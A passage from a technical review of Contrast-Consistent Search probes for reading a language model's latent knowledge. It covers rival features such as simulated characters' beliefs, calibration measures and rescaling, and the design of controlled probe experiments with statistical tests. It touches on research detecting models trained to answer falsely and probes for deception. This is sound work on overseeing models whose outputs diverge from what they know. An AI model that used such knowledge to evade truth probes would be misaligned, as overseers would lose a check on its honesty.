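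Sadiekh and colleagues say they aim to evaluate CCS probes, not improve them. For each layer, they average the results of ten training runs, which can't show whether the runs found different features. Their measures could be useful for comparing architectures or penalties if researchers calculated them separately for each run. Researchers would still need a test for rival features, because a probe that tracks which statements are acceptable could be just as consistent as one that tracks which are true.

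### Will simulated beliefs always get in the way?

Farquhar and colleagues expect future label-free methods to avoid crude distractors such as random words but still fail to distinguish a model's knowledge from the beliefs of characters it can simulate. A model trained on internet text may represent what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, because this helps to predict what they write. A character's beliefs can also be consistent, so they may satisfy any further consistency requirements that a new method adds, such as rules for "and" and "or".

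In a 2022 essay, Burns suggested that a model might contain only a few truth-like features, so a researcher could list them all and then identify the one that represents the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues reply that there are probably many such features.

A researcher may need only a few questions with known answers to choose among many candidate probes. If each question split the remaining candidates in half, ten correct answers would be enough to reduce 1,000 candidates to one. Such questions are hard to find, however, because the beliefs of a simulated human expert might match the model's knowledge on every question that people can check and differ only where nobody knows the answer. If two features agree on all the available data, changing the architecture or penalty cannot distinguish them, though it can affect which one the probe learns.

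Other researchers have tried to change that preference. Laurito and colleagues removed distractors by normalising within clusters, but acknowledge that this doesn't separate a model's knowledge from a simulated character's. The VINC-S team added paraphrase invariance to the objective, with small effects. Canavan and colleagues tried to rule out the wrong features with easy labelled questions, which worked only some of the time.

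The strongest evidence for optimism comes from Mallen and colleagues, whose probes often recovered correct answers from models trained to answer incorrectly when a prompt mentioned Bob. But the most successful probes were trained with labels and on data that excluded the Bob prompts. When the training data for CCS included those prompts, it lost most of its advantage over the floor.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore make the stronger case about CCS in its current form. Their prediction about later methods is unresolved, partly because their own experiments don't establish that the probes tracked a character's beliefs rather than matching words or likely continuations. Testing it would require a single experiment in which a character's beliefs differ from the truth, from the model's output and from the wording of the prompt.

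## Assessing calibration

Accuracy depends only on whether a probe's prediction falls above or below 0.5. Using the probability itself, for example to discard answers that score below 0.9, also requires the probe to be calibrated. A calibrated probe's probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are correct. The CCS loss does not reward calibration, and the usual methods for correcting the probabilities afterwards need labels.

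### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A probe's confidence is the probability it gives to the answer it chooses, which is p̃ for "Yes" and 1 − p̃ for "No". Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p

Few predictions have exactly the same confidence, so researchers sort them into bins, such as 0.8 to 0.9. A reliability diagram plots the accuracy in each bin against the average confidence. The points for a calibrated probe lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence.

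The expected calibration error (ECE) summarises the diagram in one number:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a probe answers 60 questions with an average confidence of 0.95 and gets 54 right (90%), then answers another 40 with an average confidence of 0.65 and gets 30 right (75%). The expected calibration error (ECE) is the weighted average of the absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy, so overconfidence in the first bin doesn't cancel underconfidence in the second, and the ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

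Small samples inflate the expected calibration error (ECE). If a perfectly calibrated probe's predictions for 100 answers were spread evenly over ten bins, chance alone would produce an ECE of about 0.1. The choice of bins also affects the ECE, so values from different studies are only roughly comparable.

### The Brier score

The Brier score is the mean of (p̃ − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if "Yes" is right and 0 if "No" is right, and it can be computed without bins. The score is the same if we compare the probe's confidence in its chosen answer with whether that answer was correct. For every "No" answer, this changes p̃ to 1 − p̃ and the outcome to 1 − outcome, which leaves the squared difference unchanged.

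*Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) notes that scores of this kind split into several parts, one of which is calibration error. The split is easy to derive. Take all questions with the same prediction p, and let o be the share of them for which "Yes" is right. Their average squared error is

o(1 − p)² + (1 − o)p² = (p − o)² + o(1 − o)

Averaging over all such groups, with ō as the overall share of "Yes", gives

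Brier score = mean of (p − o)² − mean of (o − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

The first term is the calibration error. The second is the resolution, which is large when the probe sorts questions into groups with very different shares of "Yes". The third depends only on the questions and equals 0.25 when half the answers are "Yes".

The table compares four probes on 100 balanced questions. The first three each get 86 right, with equally many errors on "Yes" and "No".

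| Confidence | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 99% | 0.017 | 0.130 | 0.137 | 0.13 |
| Always 86% | 0 | 0.130 | 0.120 | 0 |
| 96% on 50 questions (48 right), 76% on 50 (38 right) | 0 | 0.140 | 0.110 | 0 |
| Always 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0 |

The first two probes give the same answers, so their Brier scores differ only because of calibration, by (0.99 − 0.86)² ≈ 0.017. The third probe scores better still because its confidence also indicates which answers are doubtful. The last probe is perfectly calibrated but useless, so a low ECE alone doesn't show that a probe is useful.

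### Why a low CCS loss is no evidence of calibration

Training a probe with labels penalises confident errors. If the probe has to give the same confidence to 100 answers, of which 86 are right, the logistic regression loss is lowest at 0.86. CCS trains without labels, so its loss does not depend on which answers are wrong. When the two probabilities in a pair add up to 1, only the confidence loss remains, and it always falls as the smaller probability approaches zero.

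| Probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers | Accuracy | CCS loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86 and 0.14 | 86% | 0.0196 | 0.120 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 86% | 0.0001 | 0.137 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 50% | 0.0001 | 0.490 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 14% | 0.0001 | 0.843 |

The calibrated probe in the first row has almost 200 times the loss of the others. Training can turn it into the second probe just by making θ longer. The last row is the second probe with its sign reversed, so a CCS probe's calibration is undefined until someone decides which cluster means "Yes".

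CCS limits the effect of overconfidence by averaging p+ and 1 − p−. When a probe confidently rates both "Yes" and "No" as true, the average, p̃, is still close to 0.5. If such contradictions are more common on questions that the probe gets wrong, p̃ carries some information about which answers are doubtful, even though p+ and p− are both overconfident.

Training on labels doesn't guarantee calibration either. Guo and colleagues point out that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower its loss further by becoming more confident. In their experiments on image classification, deeper and wider networks had a higher ECE, and so did networks trained with less weight decay. Increasing weight decay kept improving calibration well past the setting that gave the best accuracy. They don't claim that size or weak regularisation causes miscalibration, and their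 networks were much larger than any probe. But a linear probe that separates its training data perfectly can also lower its loss by becoming more confident.

### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Both of the standard remedies leave the probe as it is and fit a function from its scores to new probabilities, using labelled examples.

Platt scaling fits a logistic regression with a single input, the probe's score z:

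q = sigmoid(az + b)

If a probe always has 99% confidence and is right 86% of the time, its scores are all about 4.6 or −4.6. Platt scaling with a = 0.4 and b = 0 reduces the confidence to 86%. Temperature scaling is the special case with a > 0 and b = 0, and *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that it leaves accuracy unchanged. Full Platt scaling can change accuracy, because b moves the threshold between "Yes" and "No" and a negative value of a reverses the answers.

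Isotonic regression finds the step function with the smallest squared error among all those that never decrease as the score rises, without assuming a particular curve. For example, if five statements, from the lowest score to the highest, are false, true, false, true and true, the fitted probabilities are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. The second and third statements get the same value because they are in the wrong order. If the scores were reversed, the order would be true, true, false, true and false, and the fitted probability would be 0.6 for every statement.

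The need for labels is awkward for a method meant to avoid them. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025), which trains calibrated probes on language models that grade answers, lists this need as a limitation because the approach doesn't work where nobody can supply correct verdicts.

### A student project on calibrating CCS

The most direct evidence on calibrating CCS comes from *Calibrated Contrast-Consistent Search* by Tao, McCann and Calero Forero, a 2023 Stanford course project that was not peer reviewed. They tested linear CCS probes on one language model, a version of DeBERTa further trained on natural language inference, using IMDB film reviews with 13 prompt wordings and BoolQ with ten.

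Besides the two rescaling methods, they tried two changes to training. One was dropout, which switches off random units at each step. A linear probe has no hidden units, so dropout can only remove components of the activation. The other was a dropout loss. It runs the probe several times with different components removed and penalises variation in the resulting probabilities:

dropout loss = ½[variance of p+ + variance of p−]

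The table shows accuracy in per cent and the Brier score, averaged over prompts.

| Method | IMDB accuracy | IMDB Brier | BoolQ accuracy | BoolQ Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 86.1 | 0.107 | 65.8 | 0.259 |
| Dropout | 86.1 | 0.103 | 65.7 | 0.243 |
| Dropout, no confidence loss | 87.4 | 0.093 | 65.4 | 0.247 |
| Dropout loss in place of confidence loss | 87.5 | 0.095 | 65.7 | 0.260 |
| Dropout loss added to CCS | 85.4 | 0.113 | 65.4 | 0.258 |
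| CCS with Platt scaling | 87.3 | 0.089 | 68.6 | 0.198 |
| CCS with isotonic regression | 72.1 | 0.155 | 66.2 | 0.225 |
| Logistic regression with labels | 93.0 | 0.055 | 80.5 | 0.139 |

On IMDB, dropout without the confidence loss lowered the Brier score by 0.014, but part of this gain comes from higher accuracy. If a probe has the same confidence in every answer, and that confidence equals its accuracy, its Brier score is accuracy × (1 − accuracy). This falls from 0.120 to 0.110 when accuracy rises from 86.1% to 87.4%. By this rough estimate, accuracy accounts for about two thirds of the gain, and for Platt scaling it accounts for about half.

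These gains mostly did not carry over to BoolQ. No change to training raised accuracy there, and the best Brier score without labels was 0.243. Plain CCS scored 0.259, worse than the 0.25 of a probe that always returns 0.5, even though its answers were right about two thirds of the time. Platt scaling corrected much of this miscalibration.

Tao and colleagues reported no error bars and did not run a full search over settings, so differences of a point or less between the training variants could easily be noise.

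It's surprising that probes trained without the confidence loss worked at all, since a constant output of 0.5 satisfies the consistency loss perfectly. In histograms of the predictions, removing the confidence loss without adding dropout moved most of them close to 0.5. Predictions stayed about as extreme as in ordinary CCS when the dropout loss replaced the confidence loss, although Tao and colleagues had expected the dropout loss to discourage extreme predictions.

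The shape of the sigmoid may explain why it didn't. Suppose that removing components changes every score by up to 20%. A score of 1 then gives probabilities between 0.69 and 0.77, while a score of 5 gives probabilities between 0.982 and 0.998. The probability varies less at the larger score because the sigmoid is nearly flat there. The dropout loss can therefore reward confidence as well as scores near zero.

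The starting point may also have helped, since an untrained probe with random weights already reached 76.8% accuracy on IMDB. Truth, or something that coincides with it on that dataset, must therefore have been prominent in these activations. Schouten and Bloem got much lower accuracy with the consistency term alone, which is another reason not to generalise from the IMDB result.

To avoid labelling each new dataset, Tao and colleagues also tried learning the Platt scaling on either BoolQ or IMDB and applying it to the other. The probes were apparently trained on the same dataset as the scaling. Their direction transferred well, with 71.0% accuracy on BoolQ and 86.7% on IMDB without rescaling, but the scale and threshold did not carry over. Rescaling learned on IMDB hardly changed accuracy on BoolQ (71.2%), but rescaling learned on BoolQ cut accuracy on IMDB to 71.5% and raised the Brier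 score from 0.113 to 0.192.

### Did sign ambiguity spoil the isotonic result?

Isotonic regression lowered accuracy on IMDB by 14 points, even though it was fitted using labels. Tao and colleagues suggest that it overfitted, and that the relationship between predicted and true probabilities is sigmoid-shaped, which is harder for isotonic regression to capture. Neither explanation is convincing, because isotonic regression can fit any increasing curve, including a sigmoid, and overfitting a function of one variable to at least 500 examples shouldn't lower accuracy this much.

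Sign ambiguity could explain the drop, but this is conjecture. CCS can return a probe whose high scores mean "No". Platt scaling can correct this by choosing a negative value for a. Isotonic regression can't, because its function never decreases. It would return roughly 0.5 for every question, as in the example with five statements. Accuracy for that prompt would then be about 50% and the Brier score about 0.25.

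A rough calculation supports the idea on IMDB. Suppose that isotonic regression did as well as Platt scaling on prompts with the right sign and failed completely on the others. An average accuracy of 72.1% would then require about 41% of the prompts, or roughly five of the 13, to have the wrong sign. The average Brier score would be 0.155, which matches the reported value. The calculation doesn't work on BoolQ, where the accuracy implies that 13% of the prompts had the wrong sign. That would give a Brier score of 0.205, but the reported score is 0.225.

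Tao and colleagues must have corrected the sign before scoring plain CCS, because a reversed probe would have a very high Brier score. They don't say whether they also corrected it before fitting the rescaling. Repeating the fit with the sign corrected first would be an easy check. Another test would be to allow only positive values of a, so that rescaling can't reverse the ranking. *LProp* (2026), a method for tracking uncertainty in AI agents, uses this restriction. If sign ambiguity is the cause, Platt scaling with this restriction should do as badly as isotonic regression did.

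Isotonic regression has worked on other probes. In *Stories in Space* (2026), it largely corrected a systematic bias in linear probes for concepts such as emotions. That fits the conjecture if those probes learned from labels, which determine the sign.

### How much of a probe's advantage is calibration?

Probes are often more accurate than a language model's answers to direct questions. Part of this advantage may come from a difference in calibration rather than from knowledge that does not appear in the model's answers.

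*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared linear probes with the models' own outputs on GPT2-XL and GPT-J. The probes were trained on labelled examples from three datasets: BoolQ, science exam questions (SciQ) and short factual claims (CREAK). The table shows accuracy in per cent for GPT-J. The last row averages the probabilities from the probe and the model, with weights chosen on 500 validation examples.

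| Method | BoolQ | SciQ | CREAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 61.8 | 84.1 | 50.4 |
| Probe | 62.5 | 88.6 | 71.0 |
| Both combined | 62.7 | 90.5 | 71.3 |

The probes were well calibrated, while the model's answers were reasonably calibrated only on SciQ. Cases where the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong were rare on BoolQ and SciQ. Most disagreements involved at least one uncertain prediction. Liu and colleagues conclude that better calibration on uncertain answers explains much of the probes' advantage. CREAK is an exception. It had many confident disagreements, but the probe was also often confidently wrong there.

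Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the probes, because the probes learned from many labelled examples and the model had none. After fine-tuning on correct question-answer pairs, GPT2-XL's own answers beat the probes by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but were 1.7 points worse on BoolQ.

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found a more extreme case. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model said yes every time. A linear probe tested on new logical structures was right 89.8% of the time. However, the model's score for "YES" minus its score for "NO" was usually higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, with an AUROC of 0.887 compared with 0.964 for the probe. The model always said yes because this difference was always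 positive. Subtracting one constant from it raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%, which removes more than three quarters of the probe's advantage. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the AUROC of the two methods differed by only 0.008.

Placing the threshold at the median gap worked just as well, and it requires knowing only that half of the conclusions are valid. Burns and colleagues' calibrated zero-shot baseline already includes much the same correction, so a misplaced threshold can't explain CCS's average lead over it.

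A probe can also be better calibrated without being better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares a probe with the probabilities stated in a forecasting model's output. Their AUROCs are almost the same (0.756 and 0.758), but the probe's ECE is 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated probabilities. When the stated probability was 0.93, the model was right only 70% of the time.

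### Calibration by type of probe

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, compared the calibration of four supervised probes, three of them linear:

- logistic regression
- a multilayer probe with hidden layers of 512, 128 and 64 units
- a linear support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the plane that separates the classes with the widest margin
- the difference of class means

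The probes were trained on simple factual statements, using Llama-3.1-8B, and tested on exam questions, trivia, questions about a passage, and summaries. The SVM had the best accuracy and calibration on the exam and trivia questions, and the best Brier scores on the other tasks.

An SVM produces scores, not probabilities, so Bao and colleagues applied Platt scaling to it, fitted by cross-validation on the training statements. They didn't rescale the other three probes, so their comparison doesn't show that SVMs are better calibrated. The difference of class means is at a particular disadvantage, because the length of its θ is the distance between the two means, which needn't match how often the probe is right. A fair comparison would apply Platt scaling to all four.

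The results show no benefit from a hidden layer. The logistic and multilayer probes varied more between training runs than the other two. Adding worked examples to the prompt sometimes made a probe better at separating right from wrong answers but worse calibrated. This happened on two datasets for the logistic probe, and on one each for the multilayer probe and the difference of class means. Bao and colleagues suspect that overconfidence explains the worse calibration.

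Imperfect probabilities can still be useful. When Bao and colleagues kept only the trivia answers that the SVM rated above 0.5, accuracy rose from 55.3% to 64.1%. They discarded a fifth of the answers, and about 20% of those discarded were correct.

### Calibration on new kinds of text

A probe's calibration is specific to a set of questions, so it can fail when the questions change, even if the probe's ranking remains accurate. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, rewrote 500 medical exam questions in four styles and trained logistic probes on the textbook style. Across four language models, AUROC fell by only 0.095 on average in the other styles. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE).

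| Style | No rescaling | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.231 | 0.086 | 0.094 |
| Patient | 0.377 | 0.151 | 0.318 |
| Clinical note | 0.356 | 0.135 | 0.215 |
| Colloquial | 0.400 | 0.166 | 0.308 |

The raw probabilities were poorly calibrated even on statements in the training style. The probes had several thousand input dimensions and only 800 training statements, so they could probably separate the training data perfectly, leaving no training errors to limit their confidence.

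Mishra and colleagues consider a probe well calibrated if its ECE is below 0.05, and conclude that Platt scaling isn't sufficient. That threshold is too strict for their test sets, which had only about 100 statements each. At that size, even a calibrated probe would typically have an ECE of 0.08 to 0.1. The textbook result after Platt scaling is therefore compatible with good calibration, while the other results suggest some remaining error.

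The two rescaling methods did about equally well on the textbook style, but isotonic regression did much worse on the other styles. Mishra and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on a small sample. They don't make clear whether they refitted the rescaling for each style. If they fitted it only on textbook statements, the results suggest that isotonic regression's more flexible curve transfers less well to other styles.

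The best threshold also varied widely between styles. For Llama-3-8B it was 0.64 for textbook text, 0.97 for patients, 1.00 for clinical notes and 0.04 for colloquial text. The effect on accuracy was smaller than these differences suggest, because many raw probabilities were close to 0 or 1. Using 0.5 throughout lowered accuracy by 2.5 to 5.5 points compared with the best threshold for each style, even though Mishra and colleagues chose those thresholds on the test data. They also tried a multilayer probe and the difference of class means, but compared only AUROC, not calibration.

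Results from other settings are mixed. The forecasting probe's ECE rose from 0.044 to 0.064 on questions from one new source and to 0.140 on another. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026), which studies forecasts that language models state in their answers rather than forecasts from probes, reports that standard rescaling methods made calibration worse on questions from a new platform. This result resembles the failed transfer from BoolQ to IMDB.

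In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a logistic probe trained on 10,000 trivia questions had an ECE of 0.075 on SimpleQA, a much harder set of factual questions. The confidence that Qwen3-14B stated had an ECE of 0.661. This result mainly shows that the probe's confidence fell on hard questions, as it should. It doesn't show that the probe could distinguish right answers from wrong ones, because the model answered only 6.6% of the questions correctly, and a probe that returned 0.14 for every answer would have about the same ECE.

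*Clustered Self-Assessment* (2026) suggests a way to calibrate probes without correctness labels. It trains a probe to predict an uncertainty score derived from the language model's own assessment of its answers. On Qwen2.5-32B, this probe's Brier score was similar to that of a probe trained on correctness labels when the test questions resembled the training questions, and substantially better when they didn't. However, the probe can only be as good as the model's self-assessment, so it lacks the independence from the model's output that motivated CCS.

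### Calibrated for the wrong feature

Calibration measures compare a probe's probabilities with outcomes on one dataset, so they can't distinguish truth from a feature that coincides with it there. Suppose a probe tracks what most people believe and gives the popular answer a probability of 0.86. On questions where the popular answer is right 86% of the time, the probe is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.120. A probe that tracks truth with 86% accuracy and the same constant confidence would have the same scores. On questions chosen to invite misconceptions, where the popular answer is right only 20% of the time, the first probe's ECE would be 0.66 and its Brier score 0.60.

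Rescaling can't fix this, because Platt scaling and isotonic regression change the probabilities assigned to a probe's scores but not the direction that produces those scores. If fitted to labels from the first set of questions, either method would leave the popular answer's probability at 0.86.

A feature other than truth that predicts correctness can also be visible in the text itself. When Villuri and colleagues had language models write out conclusions instead of judging them, a classifier that used only ten visible properties of the text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness on new material as well as probes did or better. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the classifier's AUROC was 0.947, compared with 0.818 for the probe. The models tended to fail by writing fragments and unfinished conclusions, so a probe that detected unfinished text could have been accurate and well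 calibrated on these answers without tracking truth.

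## Comparing probe designs in a controlled experiment

Published CCS experiments don't separate the effect of a hidden layer from the effect of regularisation. Levinstein and Herrmann gave detailed figures only for a multilayer probe, while Farquhar and colleagues trained only linear probes, without weight decay, on different models and texts. Separating the effects requires an experiment that varies both the hidden layer and the regularisation on the same activations.

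### Crossing architecture with weight decay

A simple design trains a probe for every combination of these settings:

| Factor | Settings |
|---|---|
| Architecture | Linear; one hidden layer of 100 units |
| Weight decay | 0, 0.01, 0.1, 1 |
| Texts | Unmodified; with a planted rival feature |
| Random seed | 50 for each combination |

This gives 2 × 4 × 2 × 50 = 800 runs per language model and dataset. The language model processes each version of the texts only once, and training small probes takes little compute. All runs use the same token, layer, normalisation method, and split into training and test questions. With a learning rate of 0.01 and 1,000 full-batch steps, the decay settings range from having no effect to erasing the starting weights.

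Every combination is needed because the effect of a hidden layer may depend on the decay. Suppose the share of runs that recover truth is as follows:

| | No decay | Decay of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 60% | 60% |
| Multilayer | 20% | 60% |

In this experiment, adding a hidden layer worsens results only when the probe is trained without weight decay. A researcher who compared a linear probe with weight decay to a multilayer probe without it would wrongly attribute the whole 40-point gap to the hidden layer.

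Some recent supervised comparisons have this weakness. *TriLens* (2026), a method for detecting false statements by language models, replaced its multilayer probe with a logistic regression that penalised large weights. The multilayer probe's AUROC was about 3.2 points higher on average, but the penalty could account for part of that gap. Mishra and colleagues tried to isolate the penalty's effect by comparing a penalised logistic probe with the difference of class means, which has no penalty. But the direction of a penalised probe approaches the difference of class means as the penalty grows, so in effect they compared a moderate penalty with an extreme one.

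The same weight decay doesn't restrain a linear probe and a probe with one hidden layer equally. Shrinking a linear probe's weights by 10% lowers its scores by 10%, apart from the bias. With one hidden layer, the score depends on the product of two layers of weights, so shrinking both by 10% lowers it by about 19%. It's therefore better to compare the architectures over the whole range of decay values than at a single one.

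Shared seeds help more with comparing weight decay settings than with comparing architectures. Two linear probes that share a seed and differ only in weight decay start from identical weights, so any difference between them after training comes from the decay. A linear probe and a multilayer probe can't start from the same weights, so their runs have to be compared as groups rather than in same-seed pairs.

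A third architecture could show whether a failure comes from nonlinearity or from the number of weights. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), which tests probes for deception, includes a quadratic probe whose score is

w·φ + φ·Wφ + b

where W is a restricted or low-rank matrix. In the simplest case, the middle term is the square of one weighted sum. For activations with 1,024 components, that probe has 2,049 adjustable numbers, compared with 1,025 for the linear probe and 102,601 for the multilayer one. It can still express the exclusive-or from the negation example, because (claim + polarity)² is 4 for the true sentences and 0 for the false ones.

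### Planting the rival

The feature that competes with truth can be a random word at the end of each text, as in the "Banana" and "Shed" experiment. Each word should appear in exactly half of the questions whose answer is "Yes" and half of those whose answer is "No". If the words were assigned purely by chance, the overlap between word and truth on 400 questions would typically differ from 50% by 2.5 percentage points.

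The rival feature also has to be about as prominent as truth. If it is too prominent, as the words were in the film reviews used with Chinchilla, a design that slightly improved the odds of finding truth might look no better than the others. The topic questions would be more informative, because the feature CCS found there depended on the random seed.

Researchers can adjust the strength of the rival feature, Alice's opinion, by changing how many times she states it. Farquhar and colleagues varied this number from zero to seven, and the number needed for probes to track her opinion instead of truth differed between models. A researcher could adjust the number in a pilot study until linear probes without weight decay recover truth in about half of the runs, then keep it fixed.

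### What to record for each run

| Measurement | What it helps to detect |
|---|---|
| CCS loss on training and test pairs, with its two terms listed separately | Overfitting, and confident but inconsistent answers |
| Accuracy on truth and on the rival | Which feature the probe found |
| Brier score | Poor calibration |
| Agreement with the other probes | Whether probes with similar accuracy give the same answers |
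| Spread over seeds | Whether the design reliably finds the same feature |

Measuring accuracy on the rival feature requires choosing the probe's sign separately. A probe that follows the word perfectly has 50% accuracy on truth, so choosing its sign by truth is arbitrary. Its accuracy on the word could then be 0% or 100%, though the probe tracks the word equally well in both cases.

An average over seeds can also mislead. If half of the runs reach 95% and the other half reach 50%, the mean is 72.5%, although no run is close to that. The share of runs that recovered each feature is more informative. The cut-offs for recovery should be fixed in advance, for example at least 80% on one feature and at most 60% on the other.

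Agreement between probes matters because accuracy can hide the effect of a penalty. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports training accuracy between 98% and 100% for logistic truth probes with three penalty strengths and with no penalty. But the features the probe relied on changed with the penalty, so the paper left this probe out of its main analysis. Two probes that are each 85% accurate would agree on about 75% of questions if their errors were independent. Agreement close to 100% suggests that they found the same feature, though that feature may not be truth.

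### Random probes and random networks

Even an untrained probe can sometimes reach an accuracy of 75%, which looks well above chance. In the replication that tested added text on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, linear probes with random weights averaged about 75% on some of the easy datasets.

Choosing the better sign explains very little of this. For independent guesses on 400 questions, accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.025. The average distance from 0.5 is about 0.8 standard deviations, so the better sign gives

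0.5 + 0.8 × 0.025 = 0.52

The other 23 points must come from information in the activations. A rough calculation indicates how much. Suppose each pair difference is a fixed shift, whose sign depends on the right answer, plus noise spread over many components. If r is the length of the shift divided by the typical length of the noise, a random direction with the better sign has an average accuracy of

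½ + arctan(r)/π

This equals 75% when r = 1. The truth-related shift would then make up half of the squared length of a typical pair difference. Truth is so prominent in such a dataset that almost any probe design would find it, so the dataset is of little use for comparing designs. A good dataset for the experiment has low random-probe accuracy and a high supervised ceiling.

Burns found the result interesting but doubted that random probes do this well on most models and datasets. He also pointed out that raising accuracy from 75% to 95% cuts the number of errors to a fifth. CCS training does improve on a random direction, but the improvement should be measured from the accuracy of random probes rather than from 50%.

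Each architecture needs its own random baseline, since an untrained multilayer probe may do better or worse than an untrained linear one. The supervised ceiling has to be measured on held-out questions. Farquhar and colleagues report training accuracy for their logistic regression, and with enough components a logistic regression can reach 100% training accuracy by fitting noise. Its success on T5-11B's topic questions is therefore weaker evidence that the activations contained the answers than it seems.

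A different baseline randomises the language model instead of the probe. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends it in a paper named after a brain-imaging study in which standard analyses found signs of social emotions in a dead fish. The procedure is to repeat the whole analysis on B randomised copies of the network and compute

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the real model) / (B + 1)

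With 20 randomised copies of a model, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. In a test on film reviews, supervised probes on every layer of BERT, an early language model, clearly beat random guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies. An untrained network still preserves some information about which words a text contains, and words like "awful" strongly predict sentiment.

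The same formula works for random probes, with 100 random directions in place of the randomised networks. This comparison tests whether training the probe helped, while the one with randomised networks tests the benefit of training the language model.

The paper also recommends reporting uncertainty over seeds, datasets and analysis choices, and reporting all the explanations that fit the evidence equally well instead of picking one. For CCS, this could mean writing that 28 of 50 runs found truth, 17 found the planted word and 5 found neither. When many explanations fit, the paper's main remedy is to restrict which ones are allowed, for example by regularisation. In CCS, this works only if the restriction excludes the rival feature more readily than truth.

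### How labels leak into the choices

Researchers can train a probe without labels and still use labels to choose between versions of it. Canavan and colleagues are unusually strict about keeping label information out of training. Even so, they chose the sign that gave their label-free probes the higher AUROC, and they used the layer where CCS did best on the unmodified mathematics questions.

| Choice | How labels leak in | Alternative |
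|---|---|---|
| Sign | Keeping the better of two scores on the test set | A small, separate labelled set |
| Layer | Keeping the most accurate layer | A layer fixed in advance, or chosen on another dataset |
| Decay and stopping point | Tuning on labelled questions | CCS loss on held-out pairs |
| Restart | Keeping the most accurate run | CCS loss on held-out pairs |

Picking the best design inflates the measured accuracy, just as picking the best layer does. If all eight combinations of architecture and decay had a true accuracy of 80% and their errors were independent, the highest measured accuracy on 400 questions would average nearly 83%. In practice it would be somewhat lower, because the errors would not be fully independent.

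No version of the CCS loss can determine a probe's sign, which is whether a high output means true or false, but a few labels are enough to do so. With 20 labelled questions, a majority vote finds the right sign about 99.8% of the time for a probe with 80% accuracy, and about 81% of the time for a probe with 60% accuracy.

Held-out loss is a reasonable way to choose the weight decay or stopping point within one architecture. But as with restarts, minimising it may favour the rival feature if it is stronger. The held-out pairs should be separate from the final test questions, or the reported test loss will be misleadingly low.

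Choosing between architectures by loss is harder to justify, because a multilayer probe can reach a low loss with features that a linear probe can't express. The main analysis should therefore report both architectures, every decay setting and all seeds. To test how a practical procedure would perform, the researcher can apply the label-free selection rule in a second analysis and report the accuracy of the selected probes.

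### Is a two-point gap meaningful?

Suppose a linear probe and a multilayer probe answer the same 400 test questions. They are both right or both wrong on 360. Of the remaining 40, the linear probe gets 24 right and the multilayer probe gets the other 16 right. The linear probe is ahead by 8 questions, or 2 percentage points.

Only the 40 questions where one is right and the other wrong can favour either probe. If the probes were equally good, each of these would be a coin toss, so the difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of √40, or 6.3. This gives

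z = (24 − 16)/√40 = 1.26

Under McNemar's test, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in five. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 5 points, so the data are compatible with a small advantage for the multilayer probe.

A comparison that treated the two accuracies as independent would be less sensitive. If both were around 85%, the standard error of the difference between them would be 2.5 points instead of 1.6, because the calculation would not account for how often the probes are both right or both wrong on the same example.

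If the proportions stayed the same, the gap would reach the usual threshold of z = 1.96 at around 960 questions. Because of chance variation, an experiment of that size would still miss the gap about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it would require nearly 2,000 questions.

McNemar's test compares two particular trained probes, so it can't show how either design would do with a different seed. Comparing designs requires treating each training run as one observation. If 30 of 50 linear runs recover truth and 20 of 50 multilayer runs do, the gap is 20 points with a standard error of about 10, so z is about 2. With ten runs of each, a split of 6 to 4 would give a z of only about 0.9. The usual ten restarts are therefore too few to reliably detect even a difference this large.

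Running more seeds doesn't show whether a result holds on other datasets. *Latent Undertow* (2026) trained several probe architectures to detect the intent behind texts, using 28 datasets at a time and testing on the 29th. The best probe's AUROC averaged 0.918 on the held-out datasets, compared with 0.998 on data from the datasets it was trained on. More flexible probes did better on average, but the ranking varied between datasets, and on one of them the linear probe detected the largest share of positive cases. The architectures also used different sets of tokens, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of flexibility.

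For a general claim about architecture, each dataset should count as one observation. If two designs were equally good, one or the other would still win on at least 8 out of 10 datasets about 11% of the time by chance, and on at least 9 about 2% of the time.

Comparing all eight combinations of architecture and decay with each other requires 28 tests. At the 5% level, one or two would be expected to look significant even if all the designs performed equally well. Researchers should choose the main comparison before looking at the results.

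### Charging a probe for its complexity

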